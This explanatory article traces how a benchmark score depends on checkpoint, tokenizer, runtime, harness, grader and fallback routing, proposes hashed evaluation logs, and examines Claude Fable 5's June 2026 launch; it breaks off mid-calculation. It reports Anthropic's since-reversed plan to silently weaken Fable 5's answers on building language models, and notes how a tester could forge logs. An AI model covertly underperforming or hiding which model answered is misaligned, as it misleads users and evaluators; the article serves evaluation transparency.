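# Tying a benchmark score to the model, tokenizer, runtime and grader that produced it

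## What stands between a trained model and its reported score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and outside testers run benchmarks on AI models to compare them and to support claims about what a model can do. The public usually sees the result as a model's name, a test's name and a percentage. For a language model, which takes in and generates text, most readers take that percentage as a fact about the weights, which are the numbers (often billions) that training has adjusted.

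To get a score from a model's weights, other software has to load them, put each question into the expected form, collect the reply, find the answer in it and mark that answer. tairc, in *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims*, calls a sentence like "Model A scored 87 percent" a compressed experiment, and the details it leaves out can matter more than the weights. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark and varied only the maximum length of the reply. The model got 0.08% of the problems right with a limit of eight tokens (the word-pieces in which such models read and write) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

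Suppose a developer publishes a model named Alder-8B, and a tester gives it this problem: "A baker packs 6 boxes of 14 rolls, then eats 3 rolls. How many are left?" The right answer is 81.

### From the files to the prompt

Alder-8B starts out as files. A checkpoint is one saved set of a model's trained weights, and a single public name often covers several checkpoints, such as the version from initial training, a version tuned to follow instructions, a corrected upload, and a quantized copy that stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Even "four-bit Alder-8B" would be ambiguous because, as Verma points out, two four-bit copies can differ in compression method and calibration data. The docs.rs documentation for *dynamo-llm 1.1.0*, a library for serving language models, lists the display name, tokenizer and prompt formatter as separate settings, so an operator can change what runs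 without changing the name.

Next, the runtime loads the checkpoint into memory. "Runtime" here means the software and hardware that load and run a checkpoint; many papers call the software part an "inference engine". Loading often involves more than copying, so the contents of memory need not match the file byte for byte, even when everything works. AWS Neuron's *Canonical Model*, a guide for programmers who use Amazon's AI chips, describes loaders that fuse blocks of weights, split them across chips, pad them and, for one model, expand compressed numbers into a longer format.

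A harness, the program that sends test items to a model and collects the results, takes the baker problem from the dataset and usually adds an instruction, such as a request to put the answer on the last line. This instruction varies between harnesses, even for the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Each library words the instruction differently, and their default temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, ranges from 0 to 1.0.

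The chat template wraps the question in fixed text and special tokens that mark where the user's turn starts and stops and where the reply should begin. It may also include a standing instruction or a switch for extended reasoning. The tokenizer, a piece of software with its own vocabulary, then converts the whole text into the numbered units that the model reads. A model can have more than one route from conversation to numbers. Mistral's documentation contrasts its own library, which converts the request directly to numbers, with the widely used transformers library, which first writes out a single string. Such differences can still matter when someone later tries to reproduce a result. For example, anyone who wants to reproduce exactly the results for one Mistral model in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) has to keep the tokenizer's old behaviour by leaving a fix for it switched off.

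### From the prompt to the published sentence

The runtime computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on five runtimes and a reference library, keeping weights, prompts, hardware and decoding settings fixed. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 78.47% on GSM8K with the reference library and 61.87% with the Ollama runtime.

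The team traced much of that gap to two Ollama defaults. Ollama put an extra start-of-text token before the prompt, even with the raw input option on, and removing the token raised the score by 7.35 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared, but a worked calculation has to repeat its own figures. Switching the penalty off raised the score by 11.67 points. Settings within a single runtime can matter too. *Attention to Detail* (2026) varied how one runtime computes attention and reuses earlier work, and accuracy changed by margins comparable to the difference between models of different sizes.

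The model returns raw output, the exact text or tokens before any answer is extracted. The evaluator is the code or model that extracts an answer from that output and grades it. For example, Alder-8B might return: "6 × 14 = 84, and 84 − 3 = 81. The answer is 81. Check: 81 + 3 = 84." A rule that takes the number after "the answer is" finds 81, but a rule that takes the last number finds 84 and marks a correct solution wrong. Verma applied three extraction rules to one saved set of real GSM8K replies and got scores of 90.37%, 87.87% and 54.59%. The last-number rule scored highest on those replies, but that doesn't mean it will do well on others.

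Grading compares the extracted answer with the reference answer. A strict comparison may reject "81 rolls" where the reference is "81". For open-ended questions, the grader is often a second language model, and Epoch AI notes that the choice of grader model can have a sizable effect on the score. Averaging the results then requires a decision about how to treat failed requests. When Epoch AI compared companies that host open models, it retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. For its public benchmarking site, it normally clears all errors before reporting a score. Both policies are reasonable, but they give different averages for the same weights.

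A statement like "Alder-8B scores 72%" leaves out most of these choices. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 conference papers that ran models locally and offered no code, and only 36% of those papers named the runtime. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a format for reporting AI evaluations, examined a large collection of published results. Maximum reply length, the setting that moved Verma's score by 93 points, was missing from 95.6% of the records, according to tairc.

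Many scores still pass through the chain with little change. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores for leading models with its own runs and found no significant difference for any model. A single run of 198 questions has a standard error of about three points, so this kind of agreement is better at excluding large errors than small ones. In the runtime experiments, the GSM8K score of another model, Qwen3 4B, changed by only 0.38 points. Whether a particular link matters depends on the combination of model, runtime and test, so it can't be inferred from the model's name alone.

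### Identity and causation

Two questions about the 72% are easy to confuse. The first, about identity, is whether the run used the weights, tokenizer and settings that the claim names. The second, about causation, is whether the answers came from the trained component, the part with learned weights that gets the credit, or by some other route.

Systems are often designed with a fallback, a second route that answers when the first does not. The fallback can be another model, a fixed text, a rule or a person. *Model Fallbacks* describes the process at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. If a customer has listed a fallback model, then by default any error can send the request there, including an over-long prompt, a moderation flag, a rate limit or an outage. The response names the model that answered in a field separate from the text, so a tester who saves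 only the text loses that information.

A bypass occurs when something other than the trained component produces an answer credited to it. Falling back to another model causes a bypass, and a cache can cause one by returning a reply stored from an earlier run of a different model. Programmers also use "fallback" for switching to equivalent code, as some AWS Neuron operations do when no AI chip is present. This is not a bypass, because the same weights still produce the answer.

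A harness may not detect a bypass. *LM Base Class*, the programming interface of the common open-source LM Evaluation Harness, defines a "model" as anything that accepts and returns strings.

Back to Alder-8B, then. The tester downloads the checkpoint, computes its hash (a short fingerprint of a file, which changes if the file changes) and finds that it matches the one the developer published. The tester then runs a 100-question test through a wrapper program that forwards a question to a larger hosted model whenever the local runtime crashes. On ten questions, the baker problem among them, the local machine runs out of memory. The hosted model answers 81, and the harness marks it correct and credits Alder-8B. The totals look like this:

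| Which model answered | Questions | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alder-8B | 90 | 63 |
| Larger hosted model | 10 | 9 |
| Reported as "Alder-8B" | 100 | 72 |

The 72% score combines answers from more than one model. Alder-8B correctly answered 70% of the questions it completed, or 63% if the ten crashes count as failures. The hash was correct before, during and after the run, and would have been correct even if the local runtime had crashed on all hundred questions.

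A second model answered some of the questions behind public scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Clinical Reasoning Under a Partially Observed Objective* (2026) describes a dental-scan project in which all 50 test cases received the same fixed paragraph.

In the opposite failure, which also happens, every answer comes from trained weights by the expected route, but the weights are the wrong ones. For example, a hosting company might serve a quantized copy of Alder-8B under the plain name, which is a form of model substitution. Comparing files or outputs with a reference copy can expose this. That comparison would help little with the crashed questions, where the tester needs each request's execution path, the sequence of components that handled it.

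### What a hash establishes

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 64-character string called a hash. Changing one byte of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. If the hash of the tester's checkpoint matches the one the developer published, the tester had the developer's file.

Khare's *A benchmark result without lineage is just a screenshot* explains that a hash can detect changed bytes, but it cannot prove who created them or when, or whether the program that collected the evidence observed everything that mattered. A hash also covers only the files that went into it. The analysis records behind *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* include a hash for every input file, but the launch records lack full hashes of the model weights, a gap the authors openly mark. A hash of the weights would still leave out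 the tokenizer and the chat template if those are in separate files. Because loading can transform the weights, a hash of the file on disk is at best indirect evidence about the numbers in memory.

A hash mismatch shows only that the files differ, because saving identical weights in a different file format changes the hash without changing the model.

### Provenance and validity

Identity and causation both belong to provenance, the question of where a score came from. (*Evaluation Cards* uses the word more narrowly, mainly for who ran the test.) Validity is the separate question of whether the test measures the ability claimed. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the thing it is meant to measure. It breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric, and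 a claim depends on all three. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is school word problems and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. Of the 445 benchmark articles reviewed in the paper, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.

A score with perfect provenance can still have poor validity. If Alder-8B had seen the baker problem in training and memorised "81", its answer would be weak evidence of reasoning, even if every step from model to score were correctly documented. Repeating the benchmark does not solve this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a benchmark can yield the same score each time and still miss much of the ability in question.

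A single setting can raise questions of both provenance and validity. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Verma measured 77.2% when a model wrote out its answers and 21.1% when the evaluator read off the probability of each answer letter at the first position after the chat template. Under that template, the letter did not reliably belong at that position. The same weights did the computing in both runs, but the lower score is almost useless as a measure of what the model knows. Provenance evidence would show which scoring method produced each number, but deciding that the second method is unsuitable takes an argument about validity.

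### Kinds of evidence, from most trust to least

When a report leaves out its method, tairc argues, readers have to rely on the reputation of whoever published it. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared format for evaluation results, therefore records whether the developer, an independent party or the contributor of the data ran the test. The kinds of evidence below start with those that require the most trust in whoever ran the test. The order is approximate, because a careful log can be better evidence than a careless experiment.

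1. An evaluation record, the stored account of a run, is only as good as the care and honesty of the tester who wrote it.
2. Logs and response data from deployed systems can show which model answered each request, provided the operator labelled the routes correctly.
3. Incident reports depend on the operator's own diagnosis, though few operators have a reason to invent an embarrassing failure.
4. Experiments that disable or replace the trained component show whether the score depends on it, and outsiders can check them if they have access to the system.
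5. Re-grading lets anyone extract and mark the answers afresh, as long as the saved raw outputs are genuine.
6. Repeat runs on a public checkpoint replace the first tester's numbers with new ones and need only an adequate description of the set-up.
7. Statistical tests of a remote service compare its replies with those of a trusted reference copy, without the operator's cooperation.
8. Attestation, a signed statement of what code and data a machine loaded or ran, moves the trust to the maker of the hardware, and a cryptographic proof moves it to mathematics and the software that checks the proof.

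## Written records: what an evaluation log must contain

Another model supplied ten of the answers behind Alder-8B's 72%, but neither the score nor the checkpoint's hash shows this. A good evaluation record links the claim to its artefacts, execution path, raw outputs and grades, so a reader could find those ten answers. The tester has to write most of the record during the run, because it is usually impossible to tell later which model answered a given request. Every field takes some effort to record, so each should be able to reveal a fault that would not show in the others.

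### Files, runtime and marking rules

An evaluation log needs a hash of the model's weights as well as the model's name, because developers sometimes replace a faulty upload without renaming it. A tester who still has last month's download then has the right name and the wrong weights, and the hash exposes the mismatch. Some systems also use an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the main checkpoint stays the same. The adapter needs its own hash (or the word "none" if there is no adapter), because the main checkpoint's hash still matches when the tester loads an outdated adapter.

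A tokenizer update can split "1319" into different pieces from the ones the model saw in training, and an edit to the chat template can remove the switch for extended reasoning. Neither changes the weights or the questions. Logging the token IDs of each prompt, the numbers the model receives, would reveal that something had changed, and separate hashes of the tokenizer and the template would show which file had changed.

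The next fields describe the runtime. Recording its version lets testers tell whether to repeat their runs if its makers later announce a bug, such as one that miscalculates long prompts. Precision, the number of bits that each weight takes up in memory, needs a separate field because a runtime can compress a full-precision file while loading it, which leaves the file's hash correct. It is safer to save the final value of every launch option, because a record of only the options typed on the command line would omit defaults such as Ollama's repetition penalty.

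The log should record the grader's version so that readers can tell whether the marking changed between two runs. Suppose a tester grades Alder-8B in March, relaxes the comparison in April so that "81 rolls" matches "81", and grades a rival model in May. The rival gets points for answers that would have been marked wrong in March. If the grader is a language model, this field should also include the model's version and its instructions.

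### One question, from prompt to grade

The rest of the record has one entry per question. Here is an invented entry for the baker problem (6 boxes of 14 rolls, minus 3), with the larger hosted model now named Cedar-L.

| Field | Entry for the baker problem | A fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Requested model and serving model | Alder-8B requested; Cedar-L answered after a memory error | Another model supplied the answer |
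| Prompt as the model received it | Full text, plus 61 token IDs from the Alder-8B attempt | A duplicated start token |
| Raw output | "6 × 14 = 84, and 84 − 3 = 81. The answer is 81." | An empty reply that scored zero |
| Stop reason | The model ended its reply | The length limit cut the reply off |
| Extracted answer | 81 | The rule picked up an intermediate figure |
| Grade | Correct | The comparison rejected a right answer |

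The log must record which model served each call. A single field for the whole run would contain "Alder-8B", which would be correct for 90 questions but not the rest.

The token IDs should come from the runtime. Ollama added an extra start token after the harness had sent the prompt, so the harness's own copy would have looked correct. Hosting companies often return only text, in which case the tester can save the request but not the IDs.

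The log should record each reply's stop reason, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the length limit had ended a reply at "6 × 14 = 84". A rule that takes the last number would extract 84, and the model would seem to have forgotten the three rolls. If the log shows that the reply hit the length limit, the tester knows to raise the limit and try again.

Empty replies like the one in the table also occur in practice. *Every Eval Ever* describes a comparison between official records from HELM, a long-running evaluation suite, and fresh local runs of the same models and tests. On one reasoning test, the official replies from the Pythia models were empty and scored zero, while the local replies contained text and scored low but above zero. With only the scores, a reader would probably blame a weak model for the zero. The saved replies pointed to a problem in how the model was served, though such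 records can't always establish the exact cause without serving details.

The same comparison showed why a log should identify each question by its content. On a product-matching test, the official and local runs followed the same procedure but used different examples, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. The same question number therefore referred to different questions in the two runs. A hash of each question's text would have made the mismatch obvious.

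### From item entries to the headline number

The aggregation rule turns the hundred grades into a score. The same grades can give 72%, 70% or 63%, depending on how the rule treats the crashes and Cedar-L's answers, so a reader needs the rule to interpret the score.

The tester can also make later edits to these entries detectable. First, the tester writes each item entry in a fixed format, with the fields always in the same order, and computes its hash, which for the baker entry might begin 7c1e. Next, the tester lists all hundred entry hashes in a run record, together with the file hashes, the runtime settings, the evaluator's version, the aggregation rule and the total of 72. Finally, the tester hashes the run record and publishes the resulting value, which here begins b90d, next to the score.

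If someone later changes "Cedar-L" to "Alder-8B" in the baker entry, the entry's hash will no longer begin with 7c1e. Updating the list to match would change the run record, which would then no longer produce b90d. A reader with the full set of entries can check every hash and recompute the 72.

Giving the entries and the run record a shared run number may not be enough. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Actions with Receipts* on AI agents that cite sources. An agent's answer can have a valid citation and a valid log of the agent's actions even though the two come from different runs. The team's remedy is a single hash computed over the claim, its exact position in the log, the log up to that point, the cited evidence and the description of the run.

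The researchers then swapped parts between records 1,280 times, and the joint hash and its checks caught 1,275 of the swaps. When the claim itself was swapped, storing a citation alongside a separate log caught 18% of the swaps, and adding a shared run number raised this only to 23%. The joint method caught 99%. In a benchmark, the equivalent would be pasting one of Cedar-L's replies into Alder-8B's record. Someone doing this could easily copy a label along with the reply, but would have to recompute a hash that covers both the reply and the run.

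### What current tools save

Inspect, an open-source evaluation program from the UK AI Security Institute, writes a log with the task's settings, the messages for each question, the model's output and the scores. The log also has fields for answers from a fallback model. The LM Evaluation Harness writes totals and settings to a results file and saves individual answers if the user turns that option on. When the model runs behind an API, either program can log only the request it sent and the reply it received, which normally doesn't include a hash of the weights in the server's memory.

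Marin, an open project that builds language models, also controls the server, so it can save more. Its launcher starts a model server, runs the chosen evaluations and writes a record.json file for each one. This file holds the full model configuration, the tasks, the generation settings, the hardware and the exact version of the evaluation software. Separate files keep the evaluator's raw results, including the answers from every extraction rule. For agent tasks, Marin leaves crashed tests ungraded, which distinguishes them from completed tests that scored zero. This would have helped the tester of Alder-8B, whose total did not show ten crashes separately.

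Marin's documentation doesn't list a hash of the weights among the contents of record.json. A model's entry gives a location, such as a storage path, and someone can overwrite the files there. Marin's lower-level tools also let a user pick "the latest checkpoint" in a folder, or load a tokenizer from a different place than the weights. Both options have practical uses, but a reader would need hashes to identify the weights and tokenizer used in a given run.

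Other tools leave more to the user. NVIDIA's *Output Artifacts*, which documents one step of its Nemotron software, calls that step's output contract "intentionally loose", and the set of saved files depends on the task. NVIDIA advises users to save the exact configuration themselves, including the tokenizer and generation settings, and to keep these identical between runs they want to compare.

*Every Eval Ever* converts logs like these, along with results from papers and leaderboards, into a common format. Each record has blocks for the source, the model, the settings and the results, and an optional file holds the individual answers. Few fields are required, since a strict format would exclude most existing results. If a setting is unknown, the record marks it as missing instead of filling in a default.

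Each run gets its own identifier, so the log can keep conflicting results. For example, the published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, include 63.7 and 48.8, and the difference came from the evaluation harness. An automatic check confirms that a submission has the right fields and data types, but it would not catch an invented score in the right format.

### How much published results leave out

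The collection behind *Every Eval Ever* draws on 31 reporting formats. On average across those formats, 100% of results include the model's name, 27% include the platform that ran it, and 23% include the temperature. The model's name may not identify the exact checkpoint, because one name can cover several.

*Evaluation Cards* applies a stricter test to about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For an ordinary benchmark, the test requires both the temperature and the maximum reply length. At least one required field was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside reports included 16.6% of these fields on average, and the developers' reports included none.

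The study also scored the documentation of each benchmark against a list of 28 fields, such as the benchmark's purpose and known limitations. The median score was 10.7%, or three fields. The collection relies partly on automatic copies of leaderboards, so some of the missing details may exist in a paper or code repository that the software didn't read. On the other hand, a result can pass the test with two settings and no information about the weights, the tokenizer or the runtime.

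The study's main proposal is to replace the usual trio of model, benchmark and score with a path of five levels:

1. the family of related benchmarks
2. the composite, a collection that reports several benchmarks together
3. the individual benchmark
4. the split, a part of that benchmark
5. the metric

Its example is the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a large set of competition problems. The path runs from the MATH family through the Artificial Analysis collection to the MATH-500 benchmark, then to its "advanced-math" split and finally to accuracy. MATH-500 contains only 500 of the MATH problems, so a reader who sees only the short label could wrongly assume that the score covers the full benchmark.

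A path still doesn't identify a run. Elsewhere in the study, GPT-5's score on MATH-500 is 98.9% according to Artificial Analysis and 84.7% according to another site, LLM Stats. The study also has a second figure from Artificial Analysis, which differs slightly from the first. A different reasoning setting could explain the slight difference, but the five levels don't include settings, which the cards store separately.

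Incomplete model names also make scores hard to compare. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the study found that one organisation reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" and another reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different models. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations reported the same metric, the gap between scores exceeded the study's 5% threshold. That threshold does not account for random variation, so some of those gaps may mean little.

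### From model names to pinned versions

Many companies that sell access to models offer two kinds of model name. A pinned version, which often has a date in its name, refers to one release. An alias, such as "alder-latest", refers to whichever release the company currently assigns to it. According to tairc's *Version Drift*, Google moves its "latest" aliases when a new release appears, OpenAI offers dated snapshots, and Anthropic distinguishes pinned identifiers from older aliases that lead to dated releases.

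An alias breaks the link between a score and a model because the same request can reach different weights on different days. If a tester uses "alder-latest" on Monday and the provider moves the alias to another version on Tuesday, a reader who repeats the test on Wednesday will be testing a different version. If the alias moves during a run, the score combines results from two versions. Some providers return the resolved version with each reply, and the tester can save it in the log.

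A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *Version Drift* cites work by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found substantial differences on several tasks. They could see only the replies, so they couldn't fully attribute the differences to new weights, because the company might also have changed a safety filter or some other hidden part of the service. Pinning a version helps with the weights, but a tester still has to track changes to instructions, tools, search indexes and grading.

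Public checkpoints can also change between runs, though hosting sites usually keep a history of revisions. A program that doesn't request a particular revision gets the current one. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested 16 public checkpoints to see whether a model's internal state contains the right answer when its output is wrong. They state that they did not pin the revisions, so a repeat run might not match theirs exactly. Readers therefore know about the uncertainty, but can't remove it without a copy of the files or their hashes.

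Substitution can also happen while researchers are building a test. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, used Google's Gemini models to turn case studies of students into test dialogues and marking criteria. When a request failed after five retries, an OpenAI model took over. GPT-5.4 mini processed seven of 302 source papers, and GPT-5.5 processed one of 518 student categories after Gemini's safety filter blocked it.

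The team expects little effect on the results and has some evidence for this. When it rebuilt part of the benchmark with GPT models and then with Claude models, the ranking of the 11 tested systems hardly changed (rank correlations of 0.925 and 0.943). A log of the tested systems' answers would not have recorded the substitutions, which is a reason to keep similar logs for the software that writes the questions and marking criteria.

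### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation have drafted guidance called AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as an initial public draft for voluntary use, with comments open until 31 March 2026.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft and gives a more detailed list. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It advises testers to keep full logs of the model's answers and of any grading by a second model, and to save the model version, the provider, the identifier of the exact evaluation code, the prompt templates, and the generation and scoring settings.

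In addition to the fields in the Alder-8B example, testers should label each run as debugging, development or final, and note which settings they tried and rejected. Both records make it harder to present the best of many attempts as an ordinary result.

The list contains no hash of the weights, although the guidance does call for "any known serving details". The guidance also warns that compression, runtime bugs or a wrong chat template can degrade a model without obvious signs in the totals. As a check, it recommends comparing results on a small exploratory set with published scores, and suggests starting with two to five questions. Five questions could expose a template that turns every reply into nonsense, but a model whose accuracy has dropped from 72% to 60% would get only 0.6 fewer right on average.

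According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a safety and security appendix to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer would struggle to demonstrate reproducibility without recording most of the fields above.

### The tester writes the record

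The party making the claim, or software it controls, supplies all of these fields. Before publishing anything, a dishonest tester could replace "Cedar-L" with "Alder-8B" in ten entries, recompute every hash and print the new final value beside the score. All the checks would then succeed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the program running the agent and the program keeping the log are both trustworthy during the run.

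An honest tester can still produce a false record. Suppose the tester hashes the new Alder-8B checkpoint on disk, but the server has been running since the day before and still has the old one in memory. The log then contains the new checkpoint's hash alongside answers from the old one. To reduce this risk, a runtime could hash each file as it reads it and include the hash with every reply. Outsiders would still have to trust the runtime, so some proposals use signed measurements from the hardware.

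A record can also be intact while its evidence fails to support its claim. In another of their tests, Hu and colleagues damaged records in nine ways, for instance by altering a quotation or reordering events, and their checks rejected all 144 damaged records. The checks accepted all 16 records whose claims had been worded to get past a simple comparison of words. The researchers expected this, and they judge whether a record has been tampered with separately from whether its evidence supports the claim.

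### Append-only logs and outside timestamps

A tester can make later changes to the run record detectable by sending its hash to a timestamping service on the evening of the run. The service signs the hash together with the time. If the tester edits an entry the next week, the record's new hash won't match the timestamped one. The service receives only the hash, not the questions or answers, so this also works for private benchmarks.

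An append-only log keeps many such values in an order that nobody can change without detection. These logs commonly use a Merkle tree. The software hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair and repeats until a single value, the root, remains. With a tree over the hundred item entries, the tester could prove that the baker entry belongs to the run by revealing that entry and at most seven hashes, while keeping the other 99 questions secret.

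A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in their original places. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses this method, and Hu and colleagues name it as a model for their own work. *Every Eval Ever* gets some of the same benefit more simply. Once its repository accepts a record, nobody edits it, and corrections and retractions are added separately.

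Logs are most useful against selective reporting when testers must register each run before they know its result. Someone who runs a benchmark five times and publishes the best score then leaves four registered runs without results. Publishing the plan in advance, known as preregistration, has a similar effect but appears to be very rare. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to such a plan and found it empty for all 635 benchmarks.

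A log can't reveal a practice run that the tester never registered. A timestamp proves only that a record existed by a certain time, not that the run took place, so a tester can invent a hundred answers and have them timestamped the same day.

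## Public scores in which a second model answered some questions

In June 2026, several testers published scores for Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, although another model had answered some of the questions. These testers had an advantage over the tester of Alder-8B because Anthropic's software reported which model had produced each reply. They still had to decide whether to count the second model's replies.

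On 9 June, Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check each request and stop the main model from responding if they detect possible misuse. Anthropic's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would respond instead, according to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

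The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing model). Anthropic set them cautiously so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. For the time being, it diverted most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, and science benchmarks contain many such questions.

Products handled flagged requests differently. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the web, desktop and mobile apps passed the request to Opus 4.8 automatically and told the user. The API, which programmers and most testers use, blocked the request and returned a reason, unless the developer had set up a fallback. Some other interfaces always switched to Opus 4.8 and logged the switch as a separate event. The same benchmark question could therefore get an Opus 4.8 answer in an app and an empty reply through the API.

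### What users could see at launch, and what changed on 11 June

At launch, Anthropic used different safeguards for one more subject, requests for help with building frontier language models. According to the original system card, which Willison quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, users would not be able to see these safeguards, and Fable 5 would not hand the request to another model. Anthropic has since rewritten that part of the card.

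The blogger thezvi reproduced the rest of the passage in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less effective at this work by changing the prompt, using steering vectors (numbers added to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour) or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. Anthropic estimated that the change would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

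On 9 June, users could see when Opus 4.8 answered a flagged question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, but not when Anthropic had weakened Fable 5's own answer about building language models.

Two days later, Anthropic announced that it would replace the invisible safeguards. It promised that these requests would also fall back visibly to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason, according to the statement reprinted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said it had chosen invisible safeguards to launch quickly, because people can probe visible ones and making those robust takes time. It called this the wrong trade-off and apologised. The changelog of the revised system card lists the replacement under the same date.

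The original wording contradicts several secondary accounts of the earlier behaviour. Fortune (2026) wrote that Fable 5 had defaulted to a less capable model when someone used it to build AI. WinBuzzer (2026) described the change as one about distillation, which had been visible from the start. Tech Jacks Solutions claimed that every flagged request had gone silently to Opus 4.8 before 11 June.

A weakened answer would still have come from Fable 5, so a field naming the model that answered would have been correct, and a tester who saved the complete response could have missed the change. Weakening answers is therefore closer to model substitution than to a fallback. The practice probably affected few public scores, because few benchmarks cover the subject and the arrangement was short-lived. On 12 June Anthropic suspended access to both models after a US government directive, and it later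 restored Fable 5.

### How the testers treated diverted questions

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested Fable 5 before its release with Opus 4.8 as the fallback and included the fallback's answers in the score. Fable 5 ranked first with 64.9 on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company disclosed that about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, had involved a fallback.

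Vals AI, another testing company, also used the fallback, because the API refused so many questions about biology and cybersecurity. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* lists four benchmarks as the main ones affected, including GPQA and the command-line coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1. The company then published a second set of scores, counting every refusal as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, compares the two sets. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the overall Vals Index from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and it dropped from second place to 94th.

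According to the same article, Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, separated Fable 5's results by which model did the work. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled alone, 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work, and 22.0% on the two combined. On the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. Comparing models on the same tasks is fairer than dropping the diverted tasks only from Fable 5's total, because the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the full test.

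However, these figures don't fit the article's statement that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. If Opus 4.8 had taken over on 35% of them, the combined rate would be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or about 21.0%. A combined rate of 22.0% implies that Opus 4.8 took over on only about 15%. The 35% might include refusals that Fable 5 recovered from on a second attempt, or the team might have weighted the tasks unequally, but the article doesn't give the task counts needed to check. Until the discrepancy is explained, the separate pass rates are more useful than the 35% figure.

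The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation. Anthropic required customers to let it keep prompts and replies from these models for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its private questions. The effect of the fallback on that test therefore remained unknown.

### Sessions, tasks and tokens

Anthropic reported at launch that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions, while Artificial Analysis found them in about 8% of tasks. Both figures can be right, because one counts sessions and the other counts tasks, and virology questions are probably less common among ordinary users than in science benchmarks.

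| Reported share | Unit | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Sessions | Users of Fable 5, according to Anthropic |
| About 8% | Tasks | Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis |
| 9% | Questions | Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, also from Artificial Analysis |
| 20.9% | Trials | Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to Anthropic |

Even within a single test, the fallback rate depends on whether you count tasks, tokens or sessions. Suppose an agent works on ten tasks, and each takes 10,000 tokens of output. In one task, a classifier stops Fable 5 after 6,000 tokens and Opus 4.8 writes the remaining 4,000. The fallback affected 10% of tasks, but Opus 4.8 wrote 4% of the output tokens. If all ten tasks ran in one session, the fallback affected 100% of sessions.

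Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the next version, Fable 5.1, in September and reported that fallback models had produced about 4% of output tokens. This is half the June figure, but that one counted tasks rather than tokens, so we can't tell from them whether fallbacks became rarer.

The share also varies widely between tests run by the same company. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports fallbacks on only 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, which consists of office work. The average for a whole index is therefore a poor guide to the share on any one test in it.

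### Working back from a blended score

If the share of diverted questions is f, then:

blended score = (1 − f) × own accuracy + f × fallback accuracy

"Own accuracy" covers only the questions the first model answered itself. In the Alder-8B example, f was 0.10, so the blended score was 0.90 × 70% + 0.10 × 90% = 72%. If a tester counts every diverted question as wrong, the score is (1 − f) × own accuracy.

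Vals AI published both scores for GPQA Diamond. If they come from the same replies, they put limits on f:

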